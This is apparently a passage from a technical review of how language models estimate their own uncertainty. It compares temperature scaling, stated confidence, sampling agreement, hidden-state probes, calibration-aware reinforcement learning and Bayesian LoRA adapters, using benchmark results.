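With two options, the confidence is sigmoid(gap/T). A question with a larger gap gets higher confidence at every temperature, so the questions stay in the same order and the AUROC cannot improve. With three or more options, the order can change. At T = 1, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 79%, and logits of 2, 1 and −10 give 73%. At T = 2.5, the confidences are 53% and 60%. But fitting T by NLL does not optimize the order, so it is not guaranteed to improve it.

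The fitted T reflects how overconfident the model was on the held-out questions. If answers with a gap of 4 are right only 60% of the time on a new subject, the correct temperature there is 9.9, but the old temperature still gives them a probability of 83%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse when the data change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a related correction, which adjusts token probabilities to match how often repeated answers agree. The correction was well calibrated on data like those it was fitted to, but on other mathematics datasets it did worse than the unadjusted probabilities.

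A single temperature can also leave a model miscalibrated on familiar data when people disagree about the right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures to one label per example, then measured calibration against the full distribution of human labels. A calibration gap remained in all nine configurations and was about thirty times larger for language than for images. The language models had at most 340 million weights, so it is unclear how large the gap would be in today's larger models.

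People also raise the temperature to make a chatbot's text more varied. This works for a single token, because the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) never falls as T rises. The entropy of longer text can fall, because software applies the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro give an example in which a toy model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.51 and B otherwise. The second is almost a coin toss after A and 99% certain after B. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of starting with A from 60% to 52%. The model then starts more often with B, after which the second token is nearly certain, so the entropy of the whole text drops from 1.077 to 1.053. The effect is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language models, but a temperature that works for one-token answers may not work for longer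 ones.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while saying "25%" scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or above 80%.

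Reasoning seems to help. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right in five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 in non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and the reasoning models did so in 61%.

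Small models are much worse at this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly the maximum confidence over 90% of the time, and the entropy of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence does. Frontier models also have trouble on harder tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six laboratories on questions whose evidence was buried. The agents stated a confidence above 80 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers, and below 50 for only 15.

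Changing the wording of a prompt can also change the confidence a model states, but most benchmarks use a single prompt, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A threshold that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This requires access to token probabilities but avoids rounding.

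### Agreement between sampled answers

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. As *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains, it can be sure of every token it writes and still be unsure of the answer as a whole. For numbers or multiple-choice letters, the share of samples that match the most common answer is already a usable confidence score. For free text, semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning:

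1. Sample k answers to the same question at a temperature above zero.
2. Put two answers in the same group if a small language model judges that each one implies the other.
3. Compute H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

If five answers split into groups of three, one and one, H is about 0.95. It is 0 if all five agree and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 if all differ. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides H by ln k, where k is the number of samples, to make scores comparable across different values of k. This gives 0.59 for the three-one-one split.

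Producing five answers instead of one requires generating five times as much text, plus up to 20 checks of whether one answer implies another. The amount of computation is similar to posterior sampling with five draws, except that the weights stay the same, so the model has to process the question only once.

Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models. Two agreement measures, Deg and EigV, ranked first overall when the models answered directly. Deg is based on the average similarity between pairs of sampled answers. The overall ranking does not reflect large differences in the results, such as those for Qwen3 4B. Sequence probability, the probability of the whole answer, takes only one run to compute.

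| Method | AUROC, trivia (TriviaQA) | ECE, trivia (points) | AUROC, programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 22 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 20 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 53 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 51 | 0.47 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 38 | 0.48 |

On Qwen3 4B, sequence probability beat both agreement measures on trivia with a fraction of the compute. On Llama 3.2 1B the result was reversed, with Deg scoring 0.81 and sequence probability 0.62. Agreement was no better than chance on programming, perhaps because two correct programs can look very different. The ECE figures are less informative than the AUROC figures because entropy is not a probability, so its ECE depends on how one converts it into a confidence.

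Agreement between samples doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Comparing answers from different models catches some of these errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones even when the samples from one model agreed. Comparing models can't catch a misconception that they all learned from similar training text.

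### Linear probes on hidden states

While a model answers, each layer produces a vector of a few thousand numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe uses this vector h to predict whether the answer is right:

P(right) = sigmoid(wᵀh + b)

Fitting w and b is ordinary logistic regression on answers with known correctness, and using the probe takes one dot product.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but its ECE was about 22 points, so it ranked answers much better than it estimated their chance of being right. Training on 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and replacing the linear probe with a more complicated network improved results little.

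Its AUROC was still 0.79 on other datasets of the same type but fell to 0.60 when the type changed, such as from trivia to multiple choice. A more compressed input, based on how much the internal states vary, started lower, at 0.76, but only fell to 0.75 across types. The compressed input is probably the better choice for anyone who can't label examples from the intended task.

Srey and colleagues also tested factual claims in longer texts by Qwen3 8B. A hidden-state probe fitted to 256 claims from biographies scored 0.78 on other claims from the same set. On eight other groups of texts it averaged 0.62, below token entropy (0.68) and semantic entropy (0.67), which need no labels.

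Other results on transfer are more encouraging. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) fitted probes to the hidden state after the model had read a trivia question but before it had written anything. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, these probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did better than the models' stated confidence. But such probes may mostly recognise hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this and finds that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states add little across questions once the question's difficulty is known, though they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

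Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, made the probes Bayesian. For each layer, they predict the change in each component of the hidden state from the layer before, using linear regression with a Gaussian posterior over its weights. They fit one set of regressions to questions the model got right and another to questions it got wrong. For a new question, the log ratio of the two likelihoods shows which set fits better, and a sparse regression combines these ratios into one score. The table gives the AUROC on MMLU.

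| Model | Highest option probability | Probe on raw hidden states | Bayesian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8089 | 0.8112 | 0.8119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.6498 | 0.8289 | 0.8291 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.7905 | 0.7947 | 0.7956 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.7430 | 0.7694 | 0.7700 |

The Bayesian step added less than 0.001 in every model, which is smaller than the variation between training folds. Such a small gain is unsurprising, because almost 100,000 training questions make the posterior over the probe's weights very narrow. That posterior also describes uncertainty about the probe, not about the language model. On TriviaQA, an ordinary sparse probe, used to save computation, had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy.

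### Training a model to predict its own correctness

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for badly stated confidence. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer and a confidence q, and gives it the reward

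R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer with an honest confidence. A logarithmic penalty would not work. With p = 0.5 and an honest q, the expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

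Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested the model on six other datasets.

| Method | ECE, HotpotQA (points) | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, stated confidence | 37 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.50 |
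| Same model with a linear probe | 10 | 0.55 | 38 | 0.53 |
| Same model with a second model as judge | 7 | 0.66 | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 3 | 0.69 | 21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without it. On other datasets, RLCR's ECE was still large, at 21 points, but it ranked answers almost as well as on its training task. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's, despite an ECE of 36 points.

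Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR on mathematics, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift its confidence between a few high values, but not to tell which answers were wrong. Between two test sets, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

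They trace this to the starting point. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and the gradient for stating a particular value is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is how often the model states that value, uᵢ is the expected reward for it and J is the average reward. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, the gradient is at most 0.001, even where 30% would be exactly right. Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained model without this further training, and a missing paragraph is a visible reason for doubt, which may be why their AUROC did rise.

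To fix this, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers per question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. Starting from this model improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. *ConfTuner* (2025) avoids reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the probabilities of the confidence tokens with a Brier loss.

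This kind of training probably uses information the model already had. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that the signal exists in the pretrained model and that training mainly improves how the model turns that signal into a stated number. If the hidden states contain no sign that an answer is wrong, training can do little to reveal the error.

### Whether output can reveal what the data left open

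Supporters of weight posteriors object that all these methods miss epistemic uncertainty. These supporters measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is also used to measure disagreement within an ensemble. With only one setting of the weights, this mutual information is zero regardless of the training data.

Suppose one model has seen a million tosses of a fair coin, and another has seen none and considers every bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so their sampled answers and semantic entropy look the same, even though more tosses would teach the second model much more than the first. It is more harmful when a model's weights give a wrong answer a probability of 99%, but other weights that fit the data equally well would give that answer a low probability. The samples all come from one setting of the weights, so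 they almost always agree. A probe or a trained self-assessment can learn from labelled errors, but it is also a point estimate fitted to limited data, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.60 on new types of question is unsurprising.

The reply is that someone deciding whether to double-check an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, whatever the reason. Damani and colleagues note that once an answer is written it is either right or wrong, so any remaining uncertainty reflects the limited information of whoever is judging it. A model can also have low epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong, for example when its training text repeats a misconception thousands of times. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained with labels.

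The available weight posteriors don't fully meet the Bayesian standard either. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) says that the mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. An approximation from an adapter posterior covers only the fine-tuned weights, and the posterior's width often depends on a setting chosen for good predictions. A model trained to predict errors can at least give an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty, because the total expected error includes it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind.

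Repeated questioning can separate the two coin models. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a score that puts a model's earlier response into the next prompt and measures how strongly the responses depend on each other. If the prompt says that one toss came up heads, the first coin model still gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the second should move to 2/3. The mutual information between two successive answers is 0 for the first model and 0.057 for the second. The method relies on the model updating on its prompt as Bayes' rule prescribes, and a real language model may instead repeat what it has just read.

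The reply is convincing when the goal is to decide which answers to check. A few hundred labelled answers from the system in use will show which score finds the most errors, whether or not it came from a posterior. The objection is stronger when someone is choosing which questions to label next, because both coin models give equally uncertain predictions but more tosses would improve only the second.

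## Testing whether calibration improves

Most papers on Bayesian fine-tuning use the same test to show that a weight posterior improves calibration. Yang and colleagues introduced it with Laplace-LoRA in 2023, and later researchers kept it so they could compare their results.

### The standard test

The test uses six sets of questions, each question with a few fixed answers. The training sets range from 640 questions (Winogrande-small) to about 9,400 (BoolQ), with the two ARC sets, Winogrande-medium and OpenBookQA in between. Researchers add a rank-8 adapter to the queries, values and output layer of a model with 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompt lists the options, and training raises the probability of the correct letter (or "True" or "False") as the next token, so the model never writes a sentence. Researchers then report accuracy, ECE and NLL on new questions from the same six sources.

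Each dataset usually gets the same number of training steps. With four examples per step, 5,000 steps make about 31 passes over Winogrande-small but only two over BoolQ, so models overfit the smallest set the most. These are the first results on Winogrande-small, which Yang and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B after 5,000 steps.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 67.4 | 31.2 | 3.15 |
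| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 67.8 | 29.4 | 2.81 |
| Last three checkpoints, averaged | 67.4 | 29.7 | 2.58 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 68.0 | 24.7 | 2.46 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 67.3 | 2.1 | 0.60 |

The uncorrected model got two thirds of the answers right, but its NLL was far worse than the 0.69 that guessing would score. Almost any method that lowered its confidence would therefore have looked impressive on this measure.

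A harder baseline is to keep the model's answers and state the same confidence for every question. If that confidence equals the accuracy a, the NLL on two-option questions is

h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

which is 0.63 for a = 0.67. Laplace-LoRA beat this by only 0.03. Nearly all of the fall from 3.15 came from removing overconfidence in general, and very little from knowing which answers deserved less confidence.

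Laplace-LoRA cut the average ECE over all six datasets from 19.8 points to 5.1 and the average NLL from 1.76 to 0.60. The exception was BoolQ, where averaging the last three checkpoints gave a slightly lower ECE (1.2 against 2.1) and NLL (0.33 against 0.34) than Laplace-LoRA and required no curvature calculation.

### Adding a temperature

Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of each training set and used it to tune the prior precision, choose a checkpoint, and fit a temperature for comparison.

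| Method | ECE, Winogrande-small | NLL, Winogrande-small | ECE, average of six | NLL, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 30.8 | 2.75 | 18.0 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 0.68 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 0.66 | 4.8 | 0.57 |

The temperature alone achieved about 97% of Laplace's reduction in average NLL, but Laplace had a lower ECE on every set except ARC-Challenge. On Winogrande-small, both methods did worse than assigning 67% confidence to every answer.

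Temperature scaling left a surprisingly high ECE there, nearly 13 points. The small validation set of 128 questions is probably not the reason, because Samplawski and colleagues later fitted a temperature for Qwen3 8B on 30,164 held-out Winogrande sentences, and 12.6 points remained. Winogrande's training sentences are probably easier than its test sentences, so a temperature fitted on them would leave the model overconfident on the test, however many were used.

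The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Laplace, which can set its prior precision from the model evidence and so train on all 640 questions. When it did, its NLL on Winogrande-small was 0.60, against 0.68 for temperature scaling with the same 640 labels split between training and validation. Averaged over the six sets, both methods had an NLL of 0.60. This comparison is rough because the checkpoints were chosen differently, but doing without a validation set does seem to help when labels are very scarce.

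### Later comparisons

The table shows results averaged over the six sets for each of four studies. The first is the original Laplace-LoRA test, without a validation set. The others are, in order, by Wang and colleagues, who developed BLoB; Shi and colleagues, who developed TFB; and Cong and colleagues (2025), who developed IVON-LoRA.

| Model and year | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
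|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 2023 | Point estimate | 76.1 | 19.8 | 1.76 |
| | Laplace | 76.0 | 5.1 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2024 | Point estimate | 77.7 | 18.1 | 1.53 |
| | Laplace | 76.8 | 11.8 | 0.65 |
| | BLoB, 10 draws | 77.6 | 5.1 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | BLoB, means only | 85.6 | 9.1 | 0.49 |
| | TFB added to those means | 85.8 | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 2025 | Point estimate | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
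| | Laplace | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| | IVON-LoRA, 10 draws | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| | BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |

BLoB's result is the most convincing of these because Cong and colleagues found it better calibrated than their own method, IVON-LoRA, although IVON-LoRA was the most accurate in their test. TFB's results look strong partly because it started from weights trained with BLoB. It improved the calibration of ordinary adapters less.

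Some of the baselines are less trustworthy. An ensemble's NLL cannot exceed the average NLL of its members, whether it averages their probabilities or their logits, because NLL is convex in both. But Wang and colleagues report an NLL of 0.57 for an ensemble on BoolQ and 0.32 for a single adapter. Either the ensemble's members were trained differently or some figures are in the wrong row. On OpenBookQA, the figures for the ensemble and for the adapter trained with weight decay do switch rows between two of their tables.

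Samplawski and colleagues also report a worse NLL for an ensemble of ten adapters (0.132) than for a single adapter (0.092) on the same task. Claims that Bayesian methods beat ensembles therefore need more care than claims that they beat a single adapter.

### Why studies disagree about Laplace

The three studies that tested Laplace report similar average NLLs, between 0.55 and 0.65. Their ECE results differ much more, most of all on ARC-Easy with Llama 2 7B.

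| Study | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | Point estimate | 84.7 | 13.4 | 1.26 |
| | Laplace | 85.1 | 5.4 | 0.49 |
| Re-implementation, 2024 | Point estimate with weight decay | 86.6 | 12.1 | 0.90 |
| | Laplace | 80.1 | 33.3 | 0.88 |

Overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE of 33.3 here. A model that gets 80% of its answers right can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average, even if it assigns 100% confidence to every answer. At least 13 of the 33 points must therefore come from underconfidence. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 47%.

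A simple coding error is unlikely, because in the same re-implementation Wang and colleagues matched the original NLL of 0.60 on Winogrande-small and the original ECE of 7.4 on Winogrande-medium. On RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, their Laplace approximation left accuracy almost unchanged and had a lower ECE than BLoB on three of five tasks.

The training settings are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues used the same settings on all six datasets, and Laplace failed outright on ARC-Challenge with those settings. To get a usable result, they halved the learning rate, used a dropout rate of 0.1, and stopped training after 5,000 of the planned 10,000 steps. The ECE was then 16.3 points, compared with about 7.4 in the original. They didn't make the same changes for ARC-Easy.

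Training the model harder probably made the posterior too wide, because the marginal likelihood is highest at a very small prior precision once the model is nearly certain of every training answer. The ARC questions are easy for these models, so training would reach that point sooner on ARC than on Winogrande.

Samplawski and colleagues provide further evidence for this. They used the original Laplace-LoRA code on Qwen3 models, so a faulty reimplementation can't be the cause. The problem grew with model size.

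| ARC-Easy | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with Laplace (%) | 80.9 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| ECE, point estimate | 16.8 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| ECE, Laplace | 5.0 | 15.9 | 31.7 | 35.1 | 40.8 |

Laplace improved the calibration of the smallest model but made it much worse for the larger ones, which had needed little correction. The 14B model, for example, was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of about 56%. Tuning the prior precision on held-out questions should prevent much of this. When Yang and colleagues tuned it that way on ARC-Easy, the ECE was 3.4. Nobody has yet rerun the failed cases with only that change, so it is plausible but not proved that a poorly tuned prior precision caused the failures.

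### Tests with little to learn

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark Samplawski and colleagues published in June 2026, is the broadest comparison so far. It covers nine methods, text models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and image-and-text models with 2 to 8 billion, using four random seeds for each result. Several of the researchers also developed ScalaBL, one of the methods tested, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The researchers also copied each method's settings from its original code instead of tuning them for the new models.

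Their main objection to the standard test is that fine-tuning hardly improves on the pretrained model's performance. They added tasks with more to learn, including questions about images.

| Task | Training examples | Accuracy before and after (%) | NLL before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2 → 91.8 | 0.95 → 0.83 |
| MathVerse (problems with diagrams) | 1,465 | 50.2 → 51.3 | 1.75 → 4.76 |
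| SLAKE (yes-or-no questions on medical scans) | 1,681 | 78.9 → 89.2 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (match a curve to its formula) | 10,000 | 67.3 → 96.6 | 1.92 → 0.09 |

If a model could already answer the questions correctly before training, a Bayesian adapter can do little except adjust its confidence, and temperature scaling does that with far less work. The results on OpenBookQA fit this view. The table gives the NLL for five sizes of Qwen3.

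| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| BLoB | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| TFB | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Temperature scaling tied with BLoB at every model size except the smallest, and it beat TFB at every size. On the two ARC sets, BLoB was a little ahead of temperature scaling with models of up to 8 billion weights and behind it with 14 billion.

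But headroom alone doesn't make a weight posterior useful. SymbolicRegressionQA has plenty of headroom, but with 10,000 training examples the ordinary adapter was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.6 points. The NLL was 0.09 for the point estimate, TFB and Laplace, 0.10 for BLoB and 0.14 for ScalaBL. On SLAKE, the medical task, the point estimate was overconfident (NLL 0.98), but temperature scaling reduced its NLL to 0.27, about the same as for ScalaBL and BLoB.

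MathVerse is more interesting because ordinary training did harm there. ScalaBL got 58.4% of the answers right, against 51.3% for the point estimate. Its NLL was 1.07, against 1.14 for the point estimate with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, so only a change in training could bring the accuracy gain. But the test set has just 315 questions, and restraining the adapter in some non-Bayesian way might work as well.

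### How the size of the training set matters

Winogrande has nested training sets that share a test set, which makes it convenient for studying the effect of more data. The table gives the NLL that Samplawski and colleagues measured with Qwen3 8B. The last row gives h(a), the score for using the point estimate's accuracy as the confidence on every question.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
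|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Laplace | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Constant confidence | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The Bayesian methods improve most on the point estimate when the training set is small, and the improvement disappears by 10,234 examples. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that these methods are most useful when training data are scarce.

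With 160 examples, temperature scaling had the lowest NLL of any method, while BLoB and ScalaBL did worse than 0.69, the NLL from assigning 50% probability to each of two answers. The clearest Bayesian advantage over temperature scaling came at 2,558 examples, where BLoB and ScalaBL scored 0.44, compared with 0.52 for temperature scaling. The same was true with the 4B and 14B models.

With 640 examples or fewer, no method beat the constant on NLL, partly because NLL heavily penalizes a few confident mistakes. The Brier score averages squared errors, which limits the penalty for each mistake. With 640 examples, BLoB's Brier score was 0.341, better than the 0.353 that a constant confidence at BLoB's accuracy would score, so its probabilities contained some information about which answers were right.

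One problem with reading the table as a test of data size is that the temperature was fitted on 30,164 validation labels, almost 190 times as many as the 160 in the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labelled sentences would train on them. A few hundred labels would probably have given a similar temperature, but even that is more than the smallest training set contains.

The number of passes also changes with the amount of data. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, which is 125 passes over 160 examples and two passes over 10,234. An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They trained Llama 2 7B for five passes over every dataset, at twice the learning rate, and compared the results with those from 5,000-step training.

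| NLL | Winogrande-small, 5,000 steps | Winogrande-small, 5 passes | BoolQ, 5,000 steps | BoolQ, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3.17 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Five passes meant much less training on Winogrande-small, and the point estimate's NLL fell by three quarters while its accuracy stayed at about 69%. On BoolQ, five passes meant more training, and the NLL doubled, so a large dataset doesn't prevent the NLL from rising if training goes on for long enough. BLoB's NLL hardly changed in either case, which is a practical advantage when the right amount of training is unknown.

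Overtraining probably also explains TFB's poor results on the small sets. After dozens of passes the training loss is close to zero, so TFB's 0.3% tolerance allows very little noise. As a result, TFB has the least effect on overtrained models, even though they need it most.

### Unfamiliar questions and noisy images

A temperature fitted on familiar questions can't adjust to unfamiliar ones, so a weight posterior ought to do better on them. In an early test, Yang and colleagues ran their OpenBookQA model on four other subjects, and Laplace reduced ECE from 34 to 38 points for the point estimate to 16 to 26. But the comparison didn't include temperature scaling, and on three of the four subjects Laplace's NLL was still worse than 1.39, the result of giving four options equal probability.

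Samplawski and colleagues repeated the test on a corrected version of MMLU, with a temperature included. The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

| Method | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 21.8 | 1.24 |
| Ensemble of ten | 19.2 | 1.08 |
| TFB | 16.8 | 0.99 |
| BLoB | 14.9 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 14.1 | 0.80 |
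| Laplace | 11.4 | 0.81 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.6 | 0.77 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL even though its temperature was fitted on OpenBookQA. It also had the lowest NLL with the 4B and 14B models, while BLoB or ScalaBL did slightly better with the two smallest. Temperature scaling probably transferred well because the Qwen3 models had already learned these subjects in pretraining. Only the adapter was new to the questions, so fine-tuning would have added a similar amount of overconfidence across the datasets.

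The ECE figures are also less precise than they look. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance. If N answers fall evenly into K bins and each has probability p of being right, the expected ECE is about

0.8 × √(K p(1 − p)/N)

With eight bins and p = 0.7, this is 3 points for the 1,267 Winogrande test questions but 10 points for a subject with 100 questions. Much of the remaining ECE in the table could be this kind of noise.

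Circuit Logic gives a cleaner change of conditions, because the same problem can appear either as a drawn circuit or as a formula. Models trained on circuits also handled formulas well. When Qwen3 0.6B was trained on formulas, however, its accuracy fell from about 84% on formulas to between 60% and 63% on circuits for every method. The point estimate's ECE rose from 3.1 points to 12.6. Fitting a temperature barely changed either figure (3.0 and 12.3), because the model was already well calibrated on formulas and there was little to correct.

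In a test closer to practice, Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to the medical scans in SLAKE. They increased the noise's standard deviation in steps up to 128, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and repeated each test ten times for each of four adapters. Every method became less accurate. At the highest noise level, the point estimate's wrong answers still had low entropy, meaning high confidence, while those from BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

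That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that gives high uncertainty for every input would also score well. A better test compares the entropy of the wrong answers with that of the right answers on the same noisy scans, and with the entropy on clean scans. A method is detecting the problem with the image only if its uncertainty rises with the noise.

### Choosing which examples to label

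Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to decide which examples people should label next, and epistemic uncertainty should be the best guide. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SymbolicRegressionQA with an 8B image-and-text model:

1. Label ten random questions.
2. Train a new adapter on all the labelled questions for 1,000 steps.
3. Score 1,000 random questions from the unlabelled pool.
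4. Label the ten with the highest scores and return to step 2.

The score was the entropy of the prediction for point estimates, including temperature-scaled ones. For the Bayesian methods, it was the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is high only when different draws of the weights give different predictions.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a lower NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did best, and ensembles and TFB also did well. BLoB, the leader on the standard test, only matched Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect Laplace failed because a few dozen examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. They suggest ScalaBL did well because it has few random numbers to learn.

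This is the best evidence in the benchmark for weight posteriors, and temperature scaling is hard to use here because fitting a temperature takes labels that active learning is meant to save. But the experiment changes both how the questions are chosen and how the adapter is trained. A Bayesian adapter trained on 50 questions would probably have a lower NLL than a point estimate even if the questions were chosen at random, since ordinary training on so few makes a model badly overconfident. To show that the posterior helps choose better questions, one would train the same kind of adapter on questions chosen by each method and at random, and compare the results.

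### A fair test

These studies omit different things, and most of the omissions show in the results. The following test would avoid these omissions.

1. Choose the stopping point separately for each method, using held-out NLL. Accuracy is a poor guide, because it stays level while confidence climbs. Yang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on Winogrande-small, and the point estimate still had an NLL of 2.75. A baseline that scores worse than equal guessing has almost certainly trained for too long, and beating it proves little.

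2. Give every method the same number of labels, counting those used for validation. With 640 labels, one method might train on all of them while another trains on 512 and uses 128 to fit a temperature or a prior precision. A validation set many times larger than the training set is an obvious warning. So is a Bayesian method with a tuned width next to a baseline that had nothing tuned.

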